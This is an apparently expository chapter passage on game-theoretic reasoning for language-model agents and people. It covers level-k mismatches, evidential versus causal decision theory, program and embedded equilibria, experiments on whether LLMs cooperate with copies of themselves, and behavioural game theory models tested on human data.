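*Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly agents can do when their levels don't fit together. Two copies of the language model Llama 3.3 70B play 15 rounds of a game. In each round, they choose between two options, and each scores 5 if their choices differ, so the highest possible score is 75. They start by choosing the same option and see only each other's last move.

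| Levels of the two agents | Average score |
|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 |
| 0 and 2 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 75 |
| 1 and 2 | 75 |

After a failure, a level-0 agent switches. A level-1 agent expects its partner to switch, so it stays. A level-2 agent expects its partner to stay, so it switches. Two agents succeed only if exactly one switches, which happens when their levels differ by one. Reasoning more deeply doesn't help in itself, since two level-2 agents do as badly as two level-0 agents, which don't model each other.

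Mu and colleagues therefore built an agent that estimates its partner's level. It keeps a hypothetical partner at each of the three levels and records how often each predicts the real partner correctly. One version always uses the hypothetical partner with the fewest errors. It scores 70 or 75 with partners whose level is fixed, but 0 with a copy of itself, because both copies revise their estimates in the same way at the same time. A second version chooses among the hypothetical partners at random, favouring those with better records. It does slightly worse with most fixed partners but averages 68 with its own copy, because the randomness allows the two copies to choose differently.

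The problem is less severe when there are more ways to succeed and the agents are less predictable. When Mu and colleagues added a third option and made the model's outputs more random, pairs with mismatched levels averaged between 40 and 66 points in the version with one round of memory. The exact zeros in the table come from a task in which agents can rarely succeed by chance.

### Finding the right model

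Language models used to have trouble with nested beliefs. In *AutoToM* (2025), Gemini 2.0 Flash correctly answered 95% of questions without nested beliefs, but only 20% of fourth-order questions, which ask what one character thinks a second thinks a third thinks a fourth thinks. *Mind the Perspective* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) largely removed this difficulty for stories. Its method works out what the first character could see, then what the second could see from the first one's point of view, and continues along the chain. With GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5, it reached 100% on Hi-ToM, a test of higher-order beliefs. Such scores may overstate how deeply a model can reason, because *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) found that many supposedly higher-order questions can be answered with much less nesting.

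*Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) tested language models in repeated hide-and-seek, which has the same structure as matching pennies. Unlike characters in a story, the opponents reacted to the player. They were programs that updated their beliefs by Bayes' rule and modelled the other player to a known depth, so Xie and colleagues could check the language model's predictions against the opponent's actual beliefs.

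When Xie and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the opponent's rules, it calculated the opponent's action probabilities almost exactly in 96.3% of 54 cases. Without the rules, its reports of what the opponent believed were less accurate than answering 50% every time. Its choices matched the best action in 66.7% of 54 decisions when it relied on its own reports, and in 96.3% when it was given the opponent's true belief. The decisions came from only six matches, and a very simple rule could have turned the supplied belief into a good choice. Still, the gap suggests that GPT-5.4 can follow recursive reasoning when it has the right model of its opponent, and that it mainly struggles to infer that model from behaviour.

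GPT-5.4 scored about 9 more points per 50-round match as the hider when it had to predict the opponent's strategy and next action, and state its own best reply, before choosing. It showed no clear gain as the seeker.

Training can reduce the difficulty without removing it. Xie and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to predict opponents, giving it each opponent's type and settings. When they withheld this information, the model's error more than quadrupled. Further training with the information missing from half of the examples reduced this error by about a third compared with training that always included it, but made predictions of the simplest opponent worse.

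*SOM* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tries to make a language model's picture of its opponent more explicit. After every move, the language model suggests beliefs that may have led the opponent from what it observed to what it did. The system adds these suggestions to a causal diagram, counts how often each recurs, and discards the less frequent ones. The language model then works through the diagram to predict the next move. Cao and colleagues found that this beat earlier prompting methods in several games. But the counts are not probabilities, so they don't measure how far an agent should trust a prediction, which Ann needed to know before she gave up a guaranteed hare for a stag.

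## What changes when the other agents reason as you do?

Both the equilibrium approach and most decision-theoretic models rely on the *independence assumption*, which says that the others' current choices do not depend on one's own. In the stag hunt, however deeply Ann models Bob, she gives the same probability to his hunting the stag this round whether or not she hunts it herself. Her move may affect his later choices, but not his current one. Nash equilibrium makes the same assumption, because an analyst checks whether Ann would gain by deviating by changing her strategy and holding Bob's fixed. Even correlated equilibrium, where outside signals link the players' actions, keeps a version of it, since a player who ignores her signal expects the others to keep following theirs.

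The assumption is usually reasonable for two strangers, but less so for software. Suppose Ann and Bob each send an agent to negotiate, and both agents run on the same language model. If Ann's agent decides to cooperate, that is evidence that Bob's agent, working through the same problem with the same network, will cooperate too. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) note in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* that such meetings are already common, partly because users tend to pick one of the few most capable models. They also cite studies that found similar errors and similar strategic choices in models from different companies. Different instructions and random sampling weaken the link between two agents but don't necessarily remove it.

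### A choice that is also evidence

Consider a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs:

| | Bob: cooperate | Bob: defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Ann: defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Bob's choice doesn't depend on Ann's, defecting gives her 1 more than cooperating, whatever she believes about him, as in the earlier version of the game.

Now suppose that Bob's choice matches Ann's with probability *q*, whichever choice she makes. Cooperating is then worth 3*q*, and defecting is worth *q* + 4(1 − *q*) = 4 − 3*q*. Cooperating is worth more when *q* is above 2/3. At *q* = 0.9, for example, cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting 1.3. The extreme case, in which Bob is an exact copy of Ann and *q* is 1, is the *twin prisoner's dilemma*.

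Saying that two agents are "60% similar" could mean that *q* is 0.6, or that *b* is 0.6, where *b* is the probability that Bob reasons exactly as Ann does rather than deciding independently. When he reasons as she does, cooperating gets her 3 instead of 1, a gain of 2. When he decides independently, cooperating loses her 1. Cooperating is therefore better if 2*b* > 1 − *b*, or *b* > 1/3. This is consistent with the threshold for *q*, because a Bob who copies Ann a third of the time and otherwise flips a coin will match her two-thirds of the time.

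### Causal and evidential decision theory

Each of these calculations averages Ann's payoffs weighted by probabilities, but they differ on which probabilities she should use. In *evidential decision theory*, which goes back to Richard Jeffrey in 1965, she uses the probability that Bob cooperates *given* her own action, and picks the action that would be the best news to learn she had taken. In *causal decision theory*, she considers only what her action would bring about. Her choice doesn't cause Bob's, so she uses the same probability that he cooperates whether she cooperates or defects, and therefore she defects.

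Causal theorists argue that Ann should defect because she cannot affect what Bob's agent does. If it cooperates, defecting gets her 4 instead of 3, and if it defects, defecting gets her 1 instead of 0. A friend who could see its choice and wanted Ann to do well would advise her to defect either way, and Ann knows this without hearing from the friend. Causal theorists add that evidence can be a bad guide to action. Suppose a gene causes both a fondness for smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Giving up smoking would be evidence that a smoker lacks the gene, but it wouldn't change the smoker's genes, so the smoker would lose a pleasure without lowering the risk of cancer.

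The case for the evidential theory is that its followers do better against their copies, and everyone can see this in advance. Two copies that reason evidentially get 3 each, while two that reason causally get 1 each. A causal theorist can reply that the evidential player was lucky to face an opponent who cooperated, and that she would have got 4 by defecting.

This reply is weak when the opponent is an exact copy. The gene influences a smoker through a desire that the smoker can notice before deciding, and once the smoker has noticed it, the decision may reveal nothing more about the gene. Ann and her copy, however, are linked by their reasoning. Ann can't find out what hers leads to and then do something else, because whatever she does at the end of it, the copy does too, so neither ever collects the 4. The reply is much stronger when two agents merely have a record of behaving alike, since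 the similarity may not extend to the present decision.

Philosophers have not settled the dispute, and there are other positions. One is Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *functional decision theory*, which treats the choices of two copies as logically linked because they are outputs of one calculation. A designer who writes one program for both players can avoid the dispute. The designer's decision causes both actions, so even a causal theorist would write a program that cooperates with its copy, if that were the only opponent it would ever meet.

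### Equilibria that allow dependence

Wolfgang Spohn proposed a solution concept for evidential reasoning, the *dependency equilibrium*, in work published in 2003 and 2007. It is a joint probability distribution over the players' actions in which every action a player takes with positive probability maximises her expected utility. The expected utility of each action is calculated using the probabilities of the others' actions given that she takes it.

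When a player's action has zero probability, the distribution doesn't determine what the others would do if she took it. Spohn's definition handles this with a sequence of distributions that give every action positive probability. Suppose the players both cooperate with probability 1 − ε and both defect with probability ε. A player is then certain to get 3 if she cooperates and 1 if she defects. As ε shrinks to zero, the distribution approaches certain mutual cooperation, which is therefore a dependency equilibrium.

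Mutual defection is also a dependency equilibrium, as is every Nash equilibrium. Others lie between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. In one, both players cooperate with probability 1/3, both defect with probability 1/3, and each of the two mismatches has probability 1/6, so the players' choices match two-thirds of the time. Both actions then have an expected payoff of 2, so neither player has a reason to prefer one. Allowing dependence thus makes cooperation possible, but it worsens the problem of equilibrium selection.

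Kundu and colleagues narrow the possibilities by fixing the dependence in advance. In their *similarity equilibrium*, all players use the same strategy, and a player who considers switching expects another player to make the same switch with probability *b* and otherwise to keep the current strategy. When *b* = 0, this is Nash equilibrium. When *b* = 1, the players choose the strategy that is best for them if everyone uses it. In the game above, mutual cooperation is the only similarity equilibrium once *b* is above 1/3. The drawback is that some games have no similarity equilibrium for intermediate values of *b*.

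In a *program equilibrium*, the dependence is causal. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the idea in 2004 for players who submit programs that can read each other's code. Suppose Ann and Bob both submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Both programs cooperate, but if Ann submitted anything else, Bob's program would defect and she would get at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs. A causal theorist can accept this because Ann's choice of program affects what Bob's program does.

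This program defects even against a partner whose code differs from its own by a single space. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a more robust one in 2019. With a small probability ε, it cooperates immediately. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would play against it and copies that move. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other, but the chain of simulations eventually ends because each level has a probability ε of cooperating immediately. Every level above copies that move, so both programs cooperate. With ε = 0.01, a program that always defects averages 1.03 against Oesterheld's program, while one that always cooperates gets 3.

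Companies may not want to publish their agents' code, and it is hard to work out a neural network's decision rule from its weights. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues therefore replace full transparency with a single number that shows each player how different the two decision rules are. They assume this number is accurate.

### Agents that predict their own actions

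An agent without such a number has to infer how similar the others are. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of agents that do this. An ordinary Bayesian player has beliefs about her environment, including Bob, and treats her own choices as coming from outside it. An *embedded* agent has beliefs about entire possible worlds that include its own behaviour, and it predicts its own actions just as it predicts everyone else's.

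This changes what the agent can learn by acting. Let *w*(λ) be the probability that Ann, as an embedded agent, gives to world λ after everything she has seen so far. If she takes action *a*, her new probability for that world is

*w*(λ | *a*) = *w*(λ) × Pr(*a* in λ) / Pr(*a*),

where Pr(*a*) is her overall prediction that she would take this action. She uses the new probabilities to predict what Bob is doing in the same round. Within each possible world, the players choose independently given the history. Their choices become linked in Ann's beliefs because she doesn't know which world she is in, and her own action is a clue. She then chooses the action with the highest expected payoff on this calculation, so she follows evidential decision theory. Meulemans and colleagues chose this theory partly because it permits more cooperation. They also point out that language models estimate conditional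 probabilities of this kind and can't easily represent a causal intervention.

One of their examples is a repeated prisoner's dilemma whose players care only about the current round, so that nobody cooperates for the sake of future rewards. The players are copies but don't know it. Each gives a probability α to the other being a copy, and 1 − α to the other having a strategy drawn independently from a large set. Take the payoffs above, let α be 0.1, and suppose that an independent opponent would defect with probability one half in each of the first few rounds. Ann starts by defecting, because 0.1 is below the threshold of 1/3, and so does Bob. A copy was certain to match her, so each round of mutual defection doubles the odds that he is one. After two rounds, her probability that he is a copy is 0.31. After three, it is

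0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9/8) ≈ 0.47.

In the fourth round, Ann cooperates. Bob has reached the same conclusion, so he cooperates as well, and they continue to do so.

Cooperation is not guaranteed. An independent opponent's strategy might be to defect for as long as Ann does, and a run of mutual defections is just as likely under that strategy as under the copy hypothesis. If α is too small compared with the prior probability of such strategies, Ann never becomes confident enough to cooperate, and the two copies defect forever.

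### What the players converge to

Meulemans and colleagues define two kinds of equilibrium for these agents. In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each player's strategy is best given her own beliefs, including her beliefs about what her actions reveal. Her predictions of what actually happens must be right, but she may be wrong about what would have happened if she had acted differently. Mutual cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma meets this definition if each player believes that, had she defected, the other would have defected too.

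In an *embedded equilibrium*, all the players use the same probability distribution over possible worlds to judge actions they don't take. If that distribution includes only worlds where both players run the same program, mutual cooperation is an embedded equilibrium. Nash equilibria result when the distribution treats the players' choices as independent.

The main theorem applies to the same kind of repeated game as Kalai and Lehrer's. For any ε > 0, with probability greater than 1 − ε, the players eventually reach a subjective embedded equilibrium in which each player's predictions are within ε of the truth. If the players also share the same prior over worlds, their play approaches that of an approximate embedded equilibrium. The theorem reduces to Kalai and Lehrer's when each player believes their own strategy is unrelated to everyone else's.

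Every player's prior must give nonzero probability to every possible history, since otherwise she couldn't work out what an unexpected action of her own would reveal. The prior must also contain a grain of truth. This is even harder to satisfy here than it was for Kalai and Lehrer, because the truth now includes the player's own strategy. She calculates that strategy from her prior, so adding it to the prior may change it. Meulemans and colleagues show that suitable priors exist, using reflective oracles and a related device of their own.

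Meulemans and colleagues also argue that a sensible prior would favour worlds containing similar agents. In the *Solomonoff prior*, a world has a probability of roughly 2⁻ⁿ, where *n* is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe one agent. Describing two unrelated agents then takes about 2,000 bits, whereas describing two copies takes 1,000 bits plus a short instruction to use the description twice. They take this saving as a reason to make α large. They prove that under the Solomonoff prior, an agent's strategy always carries some information about its environment.

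The proof is sound, but the case for a large α is weaker than the example suggests. A world with a copy is far more probable than a world with any particular unrelated agent, but there are about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ descriptions of that length, so the unrelated agents' combined probability makes up for most of the difference. Ann's initial probability that Bob is a copy therefore depends mainly on the length of the instruction to reuse the description. With a simplicity prior, she can't dismiss the possibility, but she may still need evidence from his behaviour before she cooperates.

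### How far the proofs reach

All of this is proved for idealised agents. Agents with the Solomonoff prior consider every computable world, which no real computer could do. The main theorem also assumes that agents plan perfectly over an unlimited future. Meulemans and colleagues also study agents that look only a fixed number of steps ahead, but their convergence proof for these agents needs a further condition, which they show the Solomonoff prior violates.

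The theory also predicts much less when agents have to learn their own payoffs. Any combination of deterministic strategies is then a subjective embedded equilibrium for some set of beliefs, which may be as dogmatic as those in the earlier matching-pennies example. An ordinary Bayesian player could also cooperate with a copy of herself in this setting, because she wrongly believes that her move *causes* the other player to make the same one. An observer can't tell from cooperation alone which kind of reasoning produced it.

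Meulemans and colleagues regard embedded agents as a model of today's AI agents because a language model also uses one network to predict both its own outputs and what it will observe. The analogy is reasonable, but the theorems don't establish that language models have suitable priors or plan well enough. *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* (Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence. Agents built on such models consistently settled into stable cooperation in simple social dilemmas when they planned optimally, and the researchers attribute this to the agents inferring that their partners were similar.

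### Do language models cooperate more with copies of themselves?

Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested whether a model's behaviour depends on who it thinks it is playing. In each of 20 rounds, two models each received 10 points and chose how many to contribute to a common pool, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. A contributed point returns only 0.8 to the contributor, so in the Nash equilibrium neither model contributes. If the other player always matches the contribution, each point returns 1.6.

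Long and Teplica told some models that they were playing "another AI agent" and others that they were playing themselves. Neither description identified the real opponent. GPT-4o always played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick always played Qwen3. The instructions also told each model to prioritise the collective good or its own payoff, or gave it only the rules. The table shows how much the average contribution changed when models were told they were playing themselves, over 100 games per condition. A second study changed the wording, stopped repeating the rules every round and no longer asked for reasoning.

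| Model | First study, both collective | First study, both selfish | Second study, both collective | Second study, both selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.25 | +2.98 | −0.47 | +0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.44 | +3.25 | −0.26 | +0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.10 | +1.96 | +0.35 | −0.47 |
| Qwen3 | −2.83 | +2.64 | −0.08 | −0.63 |

Evidential reasoning would predict the increases among selfish models in the first study, but it doesn't explain why models with collective instructions contributed less to a supposed copy. Most of the effect disappeared in the second study.

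In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had each of 13 models play single-round games with copies of itself. They told each model that its counterparts were running the same model and allowed no communication. A score of 0 means that the players' joint result matched the game's worst symmetric equilibrium, and 1 means that they reached the best joint outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-5.6 Luna scored about 0.5 to 0.6 and most of the smaller open-weight models scored between 0.2 and 0.65. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1 in five of the seven types of game. These scores show that copies cooperated, but not that they did so because they were copies. Testing that would require having the same models play with a different partner and comparing the scores.

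Similarity hurt agents in games that reward players for choosing different actions. Several open-weight models scored below −0.5, where −1 is the worst possible outcome, because both copies of the model tended to pick the same action. The level-0 agents that kept switching together in Mu and colleagues' experiment had the same problem.

Kundu and colleagues provide the most direct test of evidential reasoning. They told nine models how similar the other agent's decision-making was to their own, from 0% to 100%, and collected ten responses for each decision. The game was a single-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 for a lone defector and 0 for the cooperator. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*,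 reports the same pattern for recent models in other single-round dilemmas.

Six of the nine models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level, often with the causal argument that it had no control over the other agent. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but never at 100% similarity. GPT-4o chose roughly at random at every level. The models' written reasoning rarely mentioned the common good. At high similarity, up to 96% of it used arguments of the form "we reason alike, so we will choose alike", which Douglas Hofstadter called *superrationality*.

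These figures alone don't show how the models interpreted the percentage. If they took it as the probability of matching choices, cooperation should begin at 75% with these payoffs. If they took it as the probability of identical reasoning, cooperation should begin at 50%. When Kundu and colleagues raised a player's payoff by 3 or more whenever the other cooperated, three models almost always cooperated once the similarity reached only 10% to 30%. Under the matching-choices interpretation, the threshold for cooperation can never fall below 50% in a prisoner's dilemma, so these models were apparently using something closer to the identical-reasoning interpretation.

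The models were much worse at judging whether a similarity score was informative. Kundu and colleagues told five of them that the score came either from a test, such as a set of moral dilemmas or a science exam, or from comparing random coin tosses and die rolls. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to the random scores much as they did to the others. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly recognised the random scores as noise, but when the score was 100%, one still cooperated about 25% of the time and the other 67%.

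The models also overestimated how similar they were to one another. On Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test of expert knowledge, they often gave different answers. When Kundu and colleagues gave them similarity scores based on that disagreement, they almost always defected, and their average payoff was 1.02. When the models instead rated one another's answers and explanations, they gave high scores, cooperated more and averaged 1.62. Overestimating similarity raised payoffs in this experiment because both sides did it, but a model that overestimates its similarity to GPT 5.4 mini will cooperate and get nothing.

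## Which approach better predicts what people do?

Economists and psychologists have run many experiments in which people play simple games for small sums of money, usually once and against a stranger. People's choices in these games are often far from any Nash equilibrium. This is true even of professional game theorists, as Wright and Leyton-Brown (2017) point out in *Predicting human behavior in unrepeated, simultaneous-move games*.

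Osborne describes Nash equilibrium as having two components, rational choice and correct beliefs, and either could be wrong when it fails to predict what people do. Behavioural game theory, the study of how people actually play games, has produced models that relax either or both.

### Models of imperfect players

The *level-k model* keeps best responses but gives up correct beliefs. Level-0 players choose by a simple rule, usually by picking every action with equal probability. Level-1 players best respond to level-0 players, level-2 players best respond to level-1 players, and so on. If *s*ₖ is the strategy of a level-*k* player and BR means "best response to",

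*s*ₖ = BR(*s*ₖ₋₁).

The prediction for a whole population is the average of these strategies, weighted by the share of players at each level.

Suppose a large group of people each choose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Level-0 players average 50, so level-1 players choose about 33 and level-2 players about 22. In the only Nash equilibrium everyone chooses 0, but a player who chooses 0 will probably lose if most of the others are at level 1.

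In the *cognitive hierarchy* model, which Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong proposed in 2004, players allow for everyone below them and not just for the level immediately below. If *f*(*m*) is the share of players at level *m*,

*s*ₖ = BR( Σ *f*(*m*) *s*ₘ / Σ *f*(*m*) ),

where both sums cover the levels below *k*. The shares usually follow a Poisson distribution, *f*(*m*) = e^(−τ) τ^*m* / *m*!, so a single number, the mean level τ, determines all of them.

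*Quantal response equilibrium*, introduced by Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey in 1995, keeps correct beliefs but gives up exact maximisation. Players make mistakes, and costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. A player chooses action *a* with probability

P(*a*) = exp[λ*u*(*a*)] / Σ exp[λ*u*(*a*′)],

where *u*(*a*) is the action's expected utility and the sum covers all her actions. The number λ is her *precision*. If it is zero she chooses at random, and as it grows her choices approach exact best responses. In equilibrium, every player responds in this way to the others' actual strategies, mistakes included. As with Nash equilibrium, the analyst has to solve for all the strategies together.

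*Quantal level-k*, which Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson proposed in 1994, gives up both assumptions. Each level responds to the one below, but with the error-prone formula above in place of an exact best response:

*s*ₖ = QR(*s*ₖ₋₁; λₖ).

Stahl and Wilson's version stops at level 2. It also lets level-2 players be wrong about the precision of level-1 players.

Quantal response equilibrium belongs to the equilibrium approach, while level-k and cognitive hierarchy belong to the decision-theoretic one. In *A Formal Separation Between Strategic and Nonstrategic Behavior*, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2020) describe this as a contrast between two ideas of limited rationality, one in which people reason as the theory requires but make errors, and another in which their reasoning has a limited structure.

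To see how the predictions differ, suppose Ann and Bob play matching pennies, but matching on heads pays Ann 4 instead of 1:

| | Bob: heads | Bob: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: heads** | 4, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Ann: tails** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

In the Nash equilibrium, each player again has to keep the other indifferent, so Bob shows heads only 1/5 of the time. Ann still shows heads half the time, even though her prize for heads has quadrupled.

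A level-1 Ann thinks Bob is equally likely to show either side, so she expects to get 2 on average from heads and 1/2 from tails, and she shows heads. A level-1 Bob expects Ann to choose at random and has no preference, while a level-2 Bob expects heads and shows tails. Level-k and cognitive hierarchy first differ at level 3. Under level-k, a level-3 Ann is sure that Bob will show tails, so she switches to tails. Under cognitive hierarchy, she thinks Bob could also be at level 0 or 1. If the three lower levels are equally common, Bob shows heads a third of the time, and heads is still her better choice.

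The table shows the predictions with λ set to 1 in models where players make errors, and with players split equally among levels 0, 1 and 2 in models that have levels.

| Model | Ann shows heads | Bob shows heads |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 50% | 20% |
| Level-k or cognitive hierarchy | 83% | 33% |
| Quantal response equilibrium | 72% | 39% |
| Quantal level-k | 71% | 45% |

All the behavioural models predict that Ann will respond to her larger prize. Quantal response equilibrium and quantal level-k make almost the same numerical prediction for her despite their different assumptions about beliefs, so an experimenter who observed only Ann's choices could hardly tell them apart.

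### Ten data sets

Wright and Leyton-Brown compared the models on ten published sets of experiments, with 13,863 choices in 142 two-player games. They estimated each model's parameters from nine-tenths of the games, then calculated the probability, under that model, of the choices people made in the remaining tenth. They repeated this until they had tested the model on every game, then repeated the procedure with the games divided differently. Testing on separate games is important because a model with many parameters can closely fit the games used to estimate them and still predict other games badly.

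Nash equilibrium is difficult to score in this way. In 82% of the games, at least one person chose an action that has probability zero in every Nash equilibrium, so without modification the theory would score zero. Wright and Leyton-Brown therefore assumed that each player chooses at random with some probability, which they estimated from the data. Many of the games have several equilibria, and for these they reported the average, best and worst scores. They identified the best-scoring equilibrium by looking at the choices it was supposed to predict.

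Nash equilibrium's average score was lower than that of every behavioural model on eight of the ten data sets. Even its best score, which had an unfair advantage, was significantly lower than that of quantal level-k on most of them. The estimated probability that a player chose at random was well over one half, so most of the "equilibrium" prediction was random noise. Nash equilibrium did unusually well on one data set, perhaps because the players were advanced finance and accounting students.

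Models with errors and models with limited reasoning each did better on about half of the data sets. Quantal level-k, which has both features, did best overall. On the combined data, it made people's choices about 10¹⁰⁹ times as probable as random guessing did, compared with about 10⁹⁰ for cognitive hierarchy. (The factors are so large because they multiply over many separate choices.)

In the quantal level-k estimates, 32% of people are at level 0, 42% at level 1 and 26% at level 2, and level-2 players greatly overestimate how often level-1 players make mistakes. This could be a real error of judgement, or it could be an artefact of the model that arises because players sensibly allow for level-0 opponents. Wright and Leyton-Brown found support for the second explanation. A *quantal cognitive hierarchy*, in which players allow for all the lower levels, predicted slightly better with two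 parameters than quantal level-k did with five.

### How deeply do people reason?

Camerer, Ho and Chong suggested a mean level of 1.5 for the cognitive hierarchy model as a reasonable guess, but other researchers often cited it as a finding. Wright and Leyton-Brown estimated the mean level to be about half of that or less. In their introduction, they put it between 0.51 and 0.59 with 99% confidence, but in their detailed analysis they put it between 0.70 and 0.76, and they don't explain the discrepancy. For the four games with more than five actions per player, their estimate was only 0.22.

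If the mean level is 1.5, 22% of people are at level 0, and if it is 0.73, 48% are. The higher figure doesn't show that half of all people ignore their opponents, because the cognitive hierarchy model allows errors only at level 0, so any apparent mistake counts as level-0 play. When Wright and Leyton-Brown allowed for errors at every level, the estimated mean rose to 1.12, with a third of people at level 0.

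Those errors are large. The estimated precision is 0.20 with payoffs measured in cents. At that precision, someone who reasons about her opponent chooses the better of two actions 73% of the time if it is worth 5 cents more in expectation, and 88% of the time if it is worth 10 cents more.

Level-0 players may also be more sensible than random choice implies. In *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games*, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) replaced random choice at level 0 with a weighted combination of simple rules. One rule favours the action with the best worst case, another the action with the highest possible payoff, and others fair outcomes or a high total payoff. None of them requires a player to work out what her opponent wants. In the stag hunt, the first rule favours the hare and the second the stag. The change greatly improved predictions, and it helped every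 model of this kind that they tried. A level-1 player's choice depends on what she expects from level 0, so a poor description of level 0 affects the predictions for every higher level.

### A much larger set of games

Most of those experiments used small sets of hand-picked games. In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) instead randomly generated 1,208 games with two actions per player. This gave them 2,416 decision problems, since each player's side of a game counts as a separate problem. They recruited 4,900 people online, of whom 4,673 finished. Each person who finished played 20 different games, with a new opponent each time, for a total of 93,460 decisions.

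Zhu and colleagues also trained a neural network to predict choices directly from the payoffs, without any theory of how people reason. Its accuracy gives a rough upper limit on what a model could achieve with this information. They then measured each model's *completeness*, its improvement over random guessing as a share of the network's improvement:

completeness = (error of random guessing − error of the model) / (error of random guessing − error of the network).

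They averaged this ratio with the same ratio for *R*², which measures how well predictions track the differences between games. A 2024 preprint of the same work, *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, gives the figures. The mean squared error was 0.0875 for random guessing, 0.0269 for quantal response equilibrium and 0.0073 for the network, so quantal response equilibrium achieved about 76% of the network's improvement over random guessing. The ratio for *R*² was 77%, so the completeness of quantal response equilibrium was about 76.5%.

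Nash equilibrium scored 22%, which overstates its accuracy because the score depends only on *R*². Its squared error in the preprint was 0.1625, almost twice that of random guessing, so its completeness on that measure alone would have been about −94%. The equilibrium prediction gives some indication of which action is more popular, but its probabilities are far too extreme. For example, when a game has one pure equilibrium, the theory predicts that everyone will choose the same action, whereas real players are usually divided.

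A model in which everyone is at level 1, makes errors and dislikes risk scored 82%. The preprint's figures make it possible to compare different beliefs while keeping the other assumptions the same:

| Other assumptions | Level 1 | Level 2 | Quantal response equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 77.5% | 76.5% | 76.5% |
| Errors and risk aversion | 82% | 79% | 78% |
| Errors, risk aversion and possible misjudgement of others' errors | n/a | 86% | 86% |

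Moving across the table makes little difference. Quantal response equilibrium requires players to have correct beliefs about one another, yet it predicts about as well as a model in which everyone wrongly assumes that others reason one step less. In these games, most of the improvement over Nash equilibrium comes from giving up exact maximisation. The last row suggests that beliefs are wrong as well, because both models improve when players can misjudge how often others make mistakes. (At that point quantal response equilibrium is no longer strictly an equilibrium.)

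Games with two actions per player aren't ideal for telling these models apart, since several levels of reasoning often lead to the same choice. Most of Wright and Leyton-Brown's games had three actions per player, and the models with limited reasoning predicted the combined data better than quantal response equilibrium did.

### Why some games are harder

These models all assume that people are equally error-prone in every game. Zhu and colleagues relaxed this assumption by using neural networks to set the models' parameters separately for each game. Completeness rose to 96% when the model kept everyone at level 2 but let their errors, and their beliefs about others' errors, vary between games. Letting the mix of levels vary too raised completeness only to 97%. People may therefore seem to reason more deeply in some games mainly because the best response is easier to find in those games.

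Players' own errors varied more from game to game than their beliefs about others' errors did. Zhu and colleagues looked for features of the payoffs that predicted these errors and combined them into an index of complexity. A game is simpler if one of its equilibria gives both players their highest possible payoffs. It is more complex if players need more steps of reasoning to reach an equilibrium, if the two players have very different amounts at stake, or if payoffs vary a lot.

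Another feature measures how much a player has to weigh gains against losses. It equals the average size of the payoff difference between her two actions across her opponent's possible choices, minus the difference between the two actions' average payoffs. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, informing is better for Ann by 1 whatever Bob does, so the result is 1 − 1 = 0 and she has nothing to trade off. In the concert game, Bach is better by 2 if Bob goes there and Stravinsky is better by 1 if he doesn't, so the average difference is 1.5. The actions' average payoffs are 1 and 0.5, which differ by 0.5, so the result is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.

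Zhu and colleagues tested the index in a second experiment with 500 new games and about a thousand new people. In games with a higher index, players took longer, were less sure that they had chosen well, and responded less to differences in expected payoff. The index correlated only weakly with time (0.23) and uncertainty (0.24), and according to the preprint it accounts for only about a third of the variation in estimated errors.

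A measure of how rational a group of people is in one setting may not hold in another. Precision estimated from easy games will be too high for hard ones, and someone who reasons at level 2 may still choose badly if the payoffs are difficult to compare.

### What these experiments leave out

Both studies examine how people play games they haven't played before. Zhu and colleagues gave no feedback until the end, and no one played the same game twice, so players lacked the experience that, on Osborne's account, would lead them to an equilibrium. Players also had little financial reason to think carefully about any particular game, since each received $2 plus up to 50 cents based on one of their games.

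All the games had two players. Wright and Leyton-Brown cite experiments suggesting that people treat several opponents as if they were one, without fully accounting for the opponents choosing independently. They expect similar results with more players but did not test this. Zhu and colleagues also left out games without a pure equilibrium, such as matching pennies, so their scores do not measure how well people randomise.

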